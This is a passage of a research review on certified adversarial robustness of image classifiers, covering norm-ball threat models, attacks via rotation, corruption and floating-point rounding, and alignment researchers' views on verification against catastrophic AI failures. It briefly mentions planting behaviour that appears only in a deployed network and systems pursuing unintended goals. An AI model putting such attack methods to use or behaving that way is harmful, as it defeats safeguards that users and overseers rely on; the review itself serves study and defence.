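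The formula also shows that ordinary accuracy helps little. Keeping the error rate under attack to 5% would require r to be about 1 in 10,000, and Goodfellow thinks that on many tasks even the best possible classifier would err more often than that. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended reducing errors on ordinary inputs, but Goodfellow disagreed that this was a defence. Certified networks also fail against the attack, because they always give the same wrong answer to the same input. Goodfellow proposed research on models that keep changing after deployment.

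His calculation weakens part of the original objection. If attempts have no downside, an attacker hardly cares whether a mistake takes two attempts or six, so the certified network's lower accuracy adds little to the danger. Accuracy matters more when each attempt does have a downside. In Goodfellow's example, someone trying to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance risks arrest with each failed attempt, so a low error rate deters attackers.

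### A robust digit classifier outside its norm ball

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for MNIST digits, a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples with an l∞ radius of 0.3. Nobody had broken it within that radius, despite many attempts. The network had no certificate, but it was about as robust as any MNIST classifier of the time.

The new attacks only had to leave the digit readable. One could change the background by any amount. The background was every pixel more than two steps, counted horizontally and vertically, from any pixel brighter than 0.7. The network had 0% robustness to this attack. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It used no information about the network's weights, design or training data, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

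This is a fair test of whether the network could resist people who can alter an image freely, but it does not contradict Madry and colleagues' claim. Gilmer and colleagues say they expected the defence to fail, since its designers had prepared it only for changes of up to 0.3. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Madry, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats an attack outside the stated rules as useful research but not as a break of the defence.

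The experiment rules out one obvious remedy, making the ball bigger. The altered images were so far from the originals, in every norm, that a ball large enough to include them would also include images of other digits. A network that gave the same answer throughout such a ball would get some of those digits wrong.

### Why researchers used norm balls anyway

Goodfellow had already defended the norm ball for reasons that had little to do with attackers. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), a lecture at a security workshop a month before the joint paper, he called it a "toy game" and the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed for experiments. He said that real attacks would not be in the norm ball and that the game was not a current, applied security problem.

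Goodfellow valued small perturbations because they provide labels. Researchers would like to test a classifier on every possible image, but they need to know the right answer for each one, and asking people is slow and expensive. If an image is close enough to a labelled photograph of a sloth, they can assume that it also shows a sloth. This method, called label propagation, makes testing automatic. Goodfellow said that ε, the limit on the size of the change, should be as large as possible while the labels remain reliable, and he called it a misconception that researchers want the changes to be imperceptible.

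He chose the l∞ norm for the same reason. Excluding ones, which often look like sevens, the closest two MNIST images of different digits under the l2 norm are a four and a nine, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved another four by 4.8, but it was still obviously a four. An l2 ball large enough to include the noisy four could therefore also include a different digit. Under l∞, the noisy four is only 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart.

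That last figure also limits how far a label can extend around an image. Balls of radius 0.4 around two images 0.76 apart overlap, and no classifier can give two different labels to the same point in the overlap. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the problem is serious in practice. They altered MNIST digits within a fixed l∞ radius so that people would read them as different digits, and asked 40 people to label the results. When one of the researchers altered the digits by hand, the human label changed for 26% of the images at a radius of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

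Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that another group had certified at ε = 0.4 on 87% of test images. On the handmade images, it agreed with the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original digit's label for images that now showed another digit. The radius was unusually large, which was possible only because MNIST is so simple. For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the standard 8/255, reliably fooled people. It is therefore much safer to assume that images keep their original label at the radii used for colour photographs, although those radii also cover very little.

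The norm ball is also attractive because it is clearly defined. Carlini and colleagues accept that it is a highly limited model of real threats, but argue that a precise definition lets researchers measure progress. They add that a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This is true if those attackers can make every change in the ball. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign cannot set each pixel in a car's camera image to a chosen value, so robustness to such changes may be unnecessary as well as insufficient.

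Researchers still use norm balls because they are clearly defined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concedes that no norm models human perception perfectly but defends norms as explicit threat models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes the l∞ ball of radius 8/255 as the most common case for CIFAR images.

The criticism also reached people working on AI alignment through *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), which listed the joint paper first among its highlights, with a summary by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks called it "my favorite paper of the year" and welcomed it as a corrective to alarming media coverage and publicity from research labs. He did suggest that people might want imperceptible changes in one case, to alter their own photographs and defeat face detection on Facebook. He also thought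 that much of the work on small norm balls could count as solving a simplified subproblem before moving to a more realistic one.

That defence depends on methods that work inside the ball also working outside it. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple method would do both, although researchers could measure performance only inside the ball. Instead, he said, the best results for certified methods, as well as others, came from training networks directly on that measure. He reported that the resulting defences did not generalise beyond the ball.

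### How much ordinary errors should count

Goodfellow also dissented within the joint paper. His co-authors held that a defence that increases errors on ordinary test images should be assumed to make a system less secure. In a separate subsection, he replied that a standard test set may not resemble the conditions in which people use a model. For security, it also matters whether mistakes are easy to find, repeatable and shared by other models. His fast method from 2014 shows why counting mistakes can mislead. The images it produces are a vanishingly small part of all possible images, but most undefended models get them wrong and an attacker can generate them at will.

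He proposed choosing a model by estimating how often it will come under attack. In one ImageNet comparison, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The same calculation can be made for the CIFAR-10 networks above. Under attack at 8/255, the ordinary network gets every image wrong and the certified one at most 67.96%. If attackers supply a share q of the images, the two error rates are equal when

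16.66(1 − q) + 100q = 50.51(1 − q) + 67.96q,

which gives q ≈ 0.51. The certified network is guaranteed to make fewer mistakes only if more than half of all images come from attackers who obey the norm-ball rules. Few applications are likely to meet that condition, so for this network Goodfellow's more flexible test leads to much the same verdict as his co-authors' rule. A certified network that gave up less accuracy would have a lower threshold.

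### Failures without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues aimed their criticism at papers that claimed to improve security. They exempted work with other motives, such as understanding how networks generalise, and suggested that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research on small perturbations might eventually help security too.

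DeepMind's case falls partly within the exemption, because Kohli and colleagues were also worried about accidents. The fullest argument connecting accidents to norm balls is in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), also from DeepMind. It compares two quantities:

worst-case risk = the largest loss on any input that can occur,

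adversarial risk = the average, over ordinary inputs x, of the largest loss within ε of x.

Worst-case risk is the highest loss, a measure of how bad an error is, over all possible inputs. Finding it would mean searching all those inputs and knowing the right answer for each. Adversarial risk needs only a search near labelled inputs, because it is the average of the highest losses found near each one. That average cannot exceed the highest loss overall, so a high adversarial risk proves that the worst-case risk is high. For this reason Uesato and colleagues called the smaller problem of adversarial risk a "necessary subproblem", but they acknowledged that a guarantee at a fixed set of points does not cover the model as a whole.

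The inequality holds because their definition counts only nearby inputs that can occur. But in their experiments they searched the whole l∞ ball, which consists mostly of pixel patterns that no camera is likely to produce. Camera noise might in principle produce any pattern, but by the standard DeepMind's researchers set for a self-driving car, a failure matters only if it happens often enough. A computed pattern that will never arise by chance is dangerous only if an attacker puts it there.

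Carlini and colleagues give a better reason to search for worst cases even when nobody is attacking. If a determined adversary cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance, even in ways too rare for random tests to reveal. But this evidence covers only the conditions the adversary was allowed to create, and an adversary confined to a norm ball cannot create rain or a fallen sign.

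The objection that attackers have easier methods does not apply to accidents, because no one is choosing a method. The objection that norm balls omit most realistic changes still applies in full, because a natural failure need not lie close to a test image. The argument about ordinary accuracy becomes stronger, because without attackers q is zero and the certified CIFAR-10 network makes three times as many mistakes as the ordinary one. None of these objections applies to DeepMind's searches for failures in simulated drivers and mazes, because those searches did not use norm balls.

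Gilmer and colleagues recommended testing image classifiers on kinds of changes that developers had left out of training, such as new types of noise or distortion. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes a related approach by training networks on models of natural variation, including changes in lighting and weather. These methods address more of the conditions a classifier will meet in use, but they do not provide proofs.

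## The view that the methods mattered more than the norm ball

Hendrycks suggested that small norm balls might be a simplified subproblem. Some researchers on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want, held a fuller version of this view. They valued DeepMind's methods of testing, training and proof for their possible later uses, and cared less about the property DeepMind was proving. Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, explained this position in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), after Wiblin asked him to respond to Kohli's interview, which he had only skimmed.

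### One failure that nobody can undo

Christiano was thinking of a future in which people delegate a great deal of work to AI systems and a catastrophic failure would be impossible to reverse. Ordinary training adjusts a system on cases its developers have already collected, but does not constrain what the system does in a new kind of situation. If the first failure there is irreversible, the developers never get to add that case to the training data. A company testing a self-driving car can decide how many accidents per 100 million miles it will tolerate, but Christiano was worried about failures so bad that even one would be unacceptable.

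Evan Hubinger, who did research at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, showed in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a clean record is weak evidence even when conditions stay the same. Let p be the probability that a system behaves acceptably on any one run, and suppose that every value of p is equally likely before training. After m acceptable runs, the probability that the next n are all acceptable is

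∫₀¹ pⁿ(m + 1)pᵐ dp = (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

The chance of at least one unacceptable action in n uses, after m clean training runs, is therefore n/(m + n + 1). After a million clean training runs, this is about 1% over 10,000 uses and 50% over a million. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it treats a system that fails half the time as no less likely than one that almost never fails. But the system is fairly safe only if people use it far less than its developers trained it, which Hubinger considers hard to arrange. If conditions change between training and use, the formula provides no assurance.

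Other alignment researchers adopted Christiano's framing. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into the difficulty of judging an AI system's actions and the need to minimise catastrophes.

### The condition in Christiano's argument

Christiano named three main approaches to such failures: adversarial training and testing, verification, and interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). The adversary in adversarial training will always miss some situations. Christiano described verification as in some sense a response to that limitation, though he also wanted people to study its limits. Interpretability might reveal that a system would fail under certain conditions before those conditions occur.

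He told Wiblin he was "generally pretty psyched about adversarial testing and training and verification". He wanted people to get good at these techniques and think about how they would apply them to "richer kinds of specifications".

By Christiano's argument, practice on norm balls is useful preparation if researchers can apply the methods to specifications that describe catastrophic failures. Otherwise, skill at certifying image classifiers does little about the problem he described. He saw reasons for hope but did not treat the matter as settled. In 2018, he had named complexity and specification as verification's two problems, and said that specification looked at first sight more like "an unfixable deal-breaker".

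In 2018, Christiano had also distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system meets something it cannot handle and performs badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. In a malign failure, it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Christiano was mainly interested in malign failures, and thought that eliminating benign ones in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. A classifier that labels an altered sloth a race car is failing benignly, so he could support DeepMind's methods without regarding norm-ball robustness as an important goal.

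### Proof as a test with a stronger attacker

One of Christiano's reasons for hope was that verification can be seen as similar to adversarial testing. A verifier gives the attacker extra moves, including some that no real input allows. If it shows that the attacker can't win even with those moves, it has also shown that no real attacker can win.

Interval bounds, for example, treat each hidden unit's value as if it could vary independently of the others. In the small two-input network at ε = 0.1, they fail to certify robustness only because they allow combinations of hidden values that no input in the ball can produce. A better verifier rules out such combinations.

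This idea doesn't require a norm ball, but it does require a test for failure. For a classifier, the test is whether the margin is negative. For a more general system, Christiano suggested starting with a process that can detect a catastrophic action and extending it to cover the attacker's extra moves. He noted that the result would have a subtle statistical meaning and would not be a certificate in the traditional sense.

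Hubinger developed a related proposal of Christiano's, which addresses inputs that nobody can write out in advance, such as future situations that are unpredictable in detail. The adversary gives only a description, called a pseudo-input, for example "an input that contains X". Developers then penalise the system according to an estimate of

P(the description fits a situation in use) × P(the system acts unacceptably, given that it fits).

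This covers situations that no test set contains, which is a large advance on covering a ball around a photograph. The second factor is the difficult one, because someone has to estimate how the system would behave in a situation without having an example to run. Hubinger expects people to need AI help and good interpretability tools to do this, whereas in the image work a few additions were enough to bound the margin.

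The proposal asks for less than perfect behaviour. Hubinger follows Christiano in using a standard called acceptability, chosen so that a system is good enough if it always meets the standard and performs well on average. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Ideally, requiring acceptable behaviour every time should not make a hard task much harder. A property that a system can satisfy with room to spare may also be easier to verify, just as a network with a large margin is easier to certify than one with a small margin.

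### Systems that understand people and do not help them

Christiano agreed with Kohli that making AI systems do what people want is closely linked to making them more capable. He also thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution. But he disagreed with Wiblin's conclusion from Kohli's interview that people who want AI to go well need not be fussy about whether they work on safety or ordinary products.

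Christiano's reason was a distinction between work that changes when things become possible and work that changes how they turn out. He considered speeding up all AI research equally to be roughly neutral, because it brings the dangers forward along with the remedies. Someone who wants to improve the long-term outcome should therefore choose problems that other people have less reason to solve.

This affected how Christiano ranked Kohli's concerns. Kohli had compared specification to communication between people, as in his example of the child who calls a scooter a car. Christiano accepted that getting a machine to understand what someone means is hard, but he thought it could be viewed as a capability problem. Working out what would make a person happy is a small part of predicting that person, and AI systems have to get better at such predictions to be useful. Companies therefore have a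 strong incentive to solve the problem.

In the long run, Christiano worried most about a different kind of failure, in which systems understand quite well what Paul wants but "aren't trying to help Paul get what he wants". This is misalignment, the pursuit of aims that a system's developers or users did not intend, and better understanding does not remove it. Christiano saw a lot of overlap between commercial and long-term problems, but he did not expect that companies would have to solve misalignment before they could sell useful products.

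By this standard, there is a case for research on certificates. Christiano said adversarial training and verification were relevant to both short-term and long-term concerns, and that he cared about them more for the long term. Certified networks made more mistakes on ordinary images, so few companies had a commercial reason to adopt them. That suggests the market would have underfunded the research, although this matters only if the methods carry over to other problems. Safety researchers also could not count on robustness improving by itself as AI systems became more capable. FAR.AI, a research organisation, warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance.

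Proof is attractive as a safeguard against misalignment because it concerns what a system does. If a verifier proved that no input could make a system take a forbidden action, the proof would hold whatever the system's goals were. Someone would still have to specify the forbidden actions in terms a verifier can use.

Christiano guessed that he was less optimistic than Kohli. In the original transcript, he put the chance of losing most of the future's value at "like 10%". *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019), an edited version of the passage, gives "tens of percent", which could be several times higher. Either way, he did not think a good outcome depended on proofs. He thought developers without a full theory might still succeed by running their systems in exotic cases and fixing what went wrong. Even if that failed badly, he gave better than a one-in-three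 chance that people would be cautious enough for things to turn out well. On this view, better adversarial testing is worth having even if verification never reaches advanced systems.

### The traffic light

Rohin Shah discussed the Kohli interview in his Alignment Newsletter in 2019. Kohli had compared AI safety to the safety of ordinary software. Programmers tolerate bugs in most programs, but they use testing and formal verification to find bugs in critical systems such as traffic lights. Shah liked the analogy and said it had shaped much of his thinking, but he thought it failed in one respect.

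Mistakes by a traffic light can be extremely harmful, as could mistakes by advanced AI. Shah guessed that engineers can state a traffic light's safety constraints formally. At a simple crossroads, for example, one constraint might be that the lights never show green to both roads at once. Every state of the controller either satisfies or violates this, so it is clear exactly what a verifier must prove. But Shah did not think people could formally specify what they want from advanced AI, and he saw this as "a qualitative difference from previous problems we've faced". He acknowledged that Kohli had made learning specifications a key area of research, and supposed that Kohli would disagree with him, though he wasn't sure why. One possible reason is that Kohli's team expected to learn specifications from partial descriptions and feedback, which would make the difference one of degree.

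Shah's comparison is slightly uneven. The constraint on the traffic light leaves out much of what people want from the light, since one stuck on red in every direction would satisfy it. A fairer comparison would be with a similar minimum standard for advanced AI, which Christiano and Hubinger hoped acceptability could provide. That comparison still favours Shah on the main point, because anyone can write down the rule about green lights, whereas Hubinger's standard relies on an overseer, made up of people and AI systems, to recognise an unacceptable action.

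Christiano had suggested that developers could manage without a written rule by building a slow, reliable model of an overseer's judgement and verifying that a faster system agrees with it. Shah replied that specification still looked like a fatal problem for verification used alone, and that proving agreement in every case would require consulting the slow model far more often than training does. Christiano answered that the extra work might be small if the property was easy to satisfy and the task was hard. Shah agreed that the extra work was not clearly an obstacle, and still wanted more research on all three approaches because they could rule out some failures.

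Norm-ball research avoided this difficulty by giving each altered image the label of the original. This does not work in the unfamiliar situations that concerned Christiano, because they are not close to any example that a person has labelled. The methods for searching and bounding are therefore much more likely to be useful outside image research than the norm-ball specification is.

Quinn Dougherty was pessimistic about proofs in *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, which considers whether people could specify safe AI in a form that a computer can check, only in mathematical or philosophical terms, or not at all. Formal verification applies only in the first case, and Shah noted in his summary of the post that apparently nobody expects that case to hold. One commenter, who builds software-testing tools, replied that writing down safety properties is valuable even without proofs,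 because it clarifies what people mean and lets a computer search for counterexamples. Another commenter doubted that clean properties would be available, but was enthusiastic about testing systems against good but imperfect learned specifications. Such testing can find failures but can't guarantee their absence, so it is a weaker hope than the one that motivated certificates.

DeepMind's researchers, their critics and the alignment researchers who took the intermediate view disagree on four questions:

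- Which failures does a certificate protect against?
- Can people write down the properties they care about?
- Can such guarantees reach language models and agents?
- Did work on the small problem prepare researchers for larger ones?

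## Which failures does a certificate protect against?

A robustness certificate completely rules out one failure, a change of answer inside its own norm ball. Researchers can calculate how much of that guarantee carries over to other norms. They have to run experiments to measure protection against changes such as rotation, blur or fog, and most of those experiments have used networks that were trained for robustness but not proven robust. Training against small perturbations helps with noise and blur, does little against rotation, and makes networks worse at handling fog and changes in contrast.

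### From one norm to another

Suppose a verifier certifies a CIFAR-10 image for an l2 radius of 0.5. The image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker changes every number by δ, the straight-line length of the change is δ√3072, or about 55δ. This stays within the certified radius only if δ is at most

0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009.

If every number can change at once, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.009 to each, or 2.3 brightness steps out of 255. It also covers a change of 0.5 to a single number if the others stay the same.

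Converting in the other direction, from l∞ to l2, also loses a lot. An l∞ certificate of 8/255 covers some images as far as 1.7 from the original in l2 distance. But an attacker limited only by l2 distance can put the whole change into one pixel value, and the image leaves the l∞ ball as soon as that value changes by more than 8/255. The certificate therefore guarantees robustness only within an l2 radius of 8/255, or about 0.03.

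Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a general rule. For an input made of d numbers, a certificate of radius r in the lp norm guarantees a radius in the lq norm of

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r,

where 1/∞ counts as zero. Setting p = 2 and q = ∞ gives r/√d, the calculation above. The network may in fact resist larger changes than this, but the certificate does not establish it. The loss also grows with the size of the image, so certificates for large photographs convert worse than certificates for small ones.

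### Other kinds of attack

A slight rotation moves every edge in an image, which changes many pixels by large amounts. The rotated image usually lies far outside any certified ball, so no conversion formula helps.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples with an l∞ radius of 4/255. The network classified 71.0% of images correctly under l∞ attack. They then let the attacker choose, for each image, between that attack and a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Accuracy fell to 8.7%. It fell to 16.4% when the alternative was instead an l1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values.

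Training on both kinds of attack recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it to 65.7% against l∞ perturbations and rotations, and to 61.1% against l∞ and l1 perturbations. But developers have to know the possible attacks in advance, and an attacker can also combine them. A smaller rotation followed by a smaller l∞ perturbation reduced the 65.7% accuracy to 56.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that two kinds of robustness can conflict. In one example, each input has one strong clue, a number that is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak clues, which average +0.03 or −0.03 and vary randomly by much more than that. A classifier that relies on the strong clue is unaffected by tiny changes spread across the input, but an attacker can reverse its answer by changing that one number by 2. A classifier that adds up the weak clues hardly reacts to one altered number, but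 shifting every number by 0.06 can reverse its answer. In this setting, no classifier does better on average against the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. As Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, real images are much more complicated, so the proof does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

In a broader comparison, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that some robustness does carry over from one type of attack to another. The study ran 32 attacks of five types on networks that recognised 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Networks trained against l2 attacks did slightly worse under l∞ attacks than networks trained against l∞ attacks, but better under every other type. However, training against strong elastic deformations, which bend an image smoothly, made networks better at resisting those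 deformations and worse at resisting everything else.

None of these networks had certificates, so the experiments are indirect evidence about certified networks. Still, a certificate for one norm gives no reason to expect a better result against rotations. Tramèr and Boneh also expected that certifying robustness to several kinds of change at once would be harder than training against them.

### Noise, blur and fog

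DeepMind's researchers were worried about accidents as well as attacks, and for accidents the relevant changes are those that cameras and weather produce. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test from 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Their measure is an average:

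corruption robustness = average, over corruptions c, of P(the classifier is right about c(x)).

A certificate instead concerns the worst case in a small region. An average can hide the rare failures that led DeepMind to want proofs, but this average at least covers changes that people encounter.

On this test, gains in ordinary accuracy had not made networks more robust. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on uncorrupted photographs, compared with 43.5% for the older AlexNet. But the increase in errors caused by corruption was about 5% larger for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. If robustness does not improve with accuracy, there is more reason to train for it directly.

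One result supports research on norm balls. Attackers had already defeated Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence designed for small l∞ perturbations. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network fine-tuned with it changed its answer 41% less often under mild everyday distortions such as noise, blur, snow and tilting.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, offered an explanation. Justin Gilmer had led the critique of norm-ball defences a year earlier, so this partial support for them came from a critic. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an image, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that a classifier gets wrong. If the classifier is linear, its errors fill one side of a flat boundary, and the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

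d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The distance d is the radius from randomised smoothing with p = 1 − μ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 0.1 × √3072, or 5.5, from the original, which is 24 times d. An error rate of 1% in random noise therefore implies that there is an error very close to the original image.

Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were at roughly the distances predicted by the formula for linear classifiers, even though neural networks are not linear. They also used a theorem that holds for every classifier. Measured from noisy copies of an input instead of the original, the median distance to the nearest error cannot exceed −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the error rate on the noisy copies. When σ is 0.1, that median can reach 0.5 only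 if the classifier makes no more than one error in about 3.5 million noisy copies.

The result suggests that an adversarial example and a mistake on a grainy photograph often belong to the same region of errors. Training that pushes this region away from an image should then reduce both. In the experiments, adversarial training did improve the average score on the corruption test, helping most with blur, and training on random noise gave some protection against small perturbations. Madry and colleagues' MNIST network was an exception, because it resisted small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

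Adversarial training did not help with every kind of image damage. On the most severe change in contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network. It also did much worse on foggy images. Robustness to small perturbations could therefore make some natural failures more likely, including failures in fog, which a self-driving car has to handle.

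Ford and colleagues also found that tiny changes can cause failures when nobody is attacking, at least in images that are already badly degraded. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of severely noisy photographs, but only 10% of the same photographs after ordinary JPEG compression, a change people could hardly see.

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) provides more direct evidence. It tested networks trained for certification on MNIST digits with 15 kinds of corruption that were absent from their training. Certified training generally gave higher accuracy than ordinary training, in some cases much higher, but it significantly reduced accuracy on some corruptions. The clearest failure was on changes in brightness, where adversarial training also failed. Certified training did better than adversarial training on images that showed only the edges of a digit,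 and worse on images with a stripe across them. Results on CIFAR-10 were consistent with these findings.

The networks with the highest verified accuracy were not reliably the best on corrupted digits. So a developer who wants a network that works in bad weather can't choose one by verified accuracy, and has to test candidates on images of bad weather.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

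A certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball. If the ball contains images with different correct answers, the certificate guarantees that the network gets at least one of them wrong. An attacker can exploit this by changing what an image shows without changing the network's answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) calls this weakness excessive invariance and reports that networks trained for norm-ball robustness were more vulnerable to it than undefended ones.

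Tramèr and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by asking people to label altered images of digits. One researcher edited digits by hand, and the study also included an automated attack. For each digit, the attack searched for the closest example of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original. Each person labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

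| Change to the digit | Share that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| About 26 pixels changed by any amount, automated | 55% |
| l∞ radius 0.3, automated | 21% |
| l∞ radius 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| l∞ radius 0.4, automated | 37% |
| l∞ radius 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The certified network did badly on the handmade images, and the automated ones show why ordinary scoring would miss the problem. On automated images with a radius of 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as a robust network should, but it agreed with people who looked at the altered images only 63% of the time.

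Undefended networks did better on these images. An undefended network agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time when an automated change of 0.3 had led them to relabel a digit, while the network that Madry and colleagues had trained for that radius never agreed. The sample is small, because the automated attack changed the label people gave to only 21 of its 100 images. But Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern across a range of training radii. Even training for l∞ radii below 0.1 left networks more vulnerable than ordinary training did when the attacker could make larger changes.

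Ordinary tests miss a network's reliance on unreliable clues because the test images are too uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is probably a poor guide to whether a handwritten digit is an eight, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, and small perturbations barely affect it. A network that relies on such a clue can pass both an accuracy test and verification, then fail when someone redraws the digit.

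Researchers cannot expect to find a perfect measure of distance first and then use it to make classifiers robust. Such a measure would place every image of a sloth closer to a given sloth image than any image of something else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing it is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had the measure could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example.

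When the measure is imperfect, every choice of radius has a drawback. A radius small enough to exclude images of other things also excludes many images of the same thing, which the network may still get wrong. A larger radius includes images whose label should change. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of length 19 in the l2 norm, while random noise of the same length is invisible. Certified l2 radii on ImageNet are around 1 or less, so they exclude the pineapple image, but they also exclude most of the harmless noise.

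### What an operator learns from a certificate

Papers report certificates for test images that people have labelled. A classifier used in a bank or a car receives unlabelled images, some of which an attacker may already have altered. Cullen and colleagues point out that a verifier can certify the altered images too.

The small network from the first section shows how this can happen. At the input (0.6, 0.2) it outputs A, and the answer stays the same for any change of less than 0.15 to either number. Suppose an attacker raises the second number to 0.5. The hidden units become h1 = 0.1 and h2 = 0.6, the margin is −0.3, and the network outputs B. This answer also stays the same for any change of less than 0.15 to either number of the altered input, so an operator who sees only that input gets a certificate for the wrong answer as large as the one for the right answer.

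The certificate still limits the attacker. Certified balls with different answers cannot overlap, so the attacker had to move the input by at least 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. If the operator knows that nobody can change an input by as much as 0.15, the original must lie inside the ball around the altered input, and the network would have given it the same answer. This reasoning works only if the operator knows the attacker's limit, and operators of real systems rarely do.

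An operator might treat an unusually small certificate as a sign of tampering, since altered inputs tend to lie near the boundary between classes. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificate size may be a rough warning sign, but say that no theory supports using it this way. They also say certificates can help attackers, because their sizes reveal how far an input must move before the model's answer changes. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

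Their larger worry is about the word "guarantee". A company that believes its model is certified against attack may see no need for other defences, and the result could be "more security theater than actual security". They accept the objection that partial protection is still protection, but they still think complacency is likely, especially among people who do not know which norm and radius a certificate covers.

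Both points can be true, because the reply is about the network and the worry is about the people using it. Cullen and colleagues call for studies of organisations, which could show whether operators relax their other defences. They support their prediction partly by comparing certification with differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting personal data, where companies could use formal guarantees as advertising. The comparison makes the worry plausible but does not show how common the problem is. Stating clearly what each certificate covers would remove much of the danger.

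### When rounding breaks the proof

A certificate can also fail inside the ball it covers, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network rounds its calculations when it runs. If the smallest margin in the ball is 10⁻⁸, the proof is valid in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding can easily make the margin negative.

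In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to attack ordinary trained networks. They started with an image that a complete verifier had certified and darkened it until the certificate only just held. They then used the verifier to find the image in the certified ball with the lowest margin, which was now almost zero. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image until rounding errors changed the running network's answer.

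They found such images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on several standard implementations. The implementations add up the same numbers in different ways and make different rounding errors, so each needed its own search. The starting images had been darkened to make the proof fragile, so the attack did not show that certificates for ordinary photographs were wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) later reported violations within the certified radii of unaltered test images.

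If a network's developers trained it honestly, rounding mainly threatens certificates with almost no margin. A network from an untrusted supplier is a greater risk, since Szász and colleagues showed that someone can plant behaviour that appears only in the deployed version.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds, but this requires information about how the deployed network will compute. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds cover the rounded result if the verifier follows the order of operations that produces the most extreme value. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so it may be unclear which order that is. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one solution because its rounding errors are easier to bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding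 in floating-point networks, with experiments on image classifiers of eight to twelve hidden layers. Rounding is a serious engineering problem, but unlike the choice of norm, it does not call into question whether researchers are proving the right property.

### How many images get a certificate, and at what cost

This protection applies only to images that a verifier can certify. Mao and colleagues tuned six certified training methods under the same conditions. The table shows the best verified accuracy at each standard radius, along with the accuracy on unaltered images of that network and of an ordinary network of the same design.

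| Images | ε (l∞) | Ordinary network, unaltered images | Certified network, unaltered images | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.16% | 98.52% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.56% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
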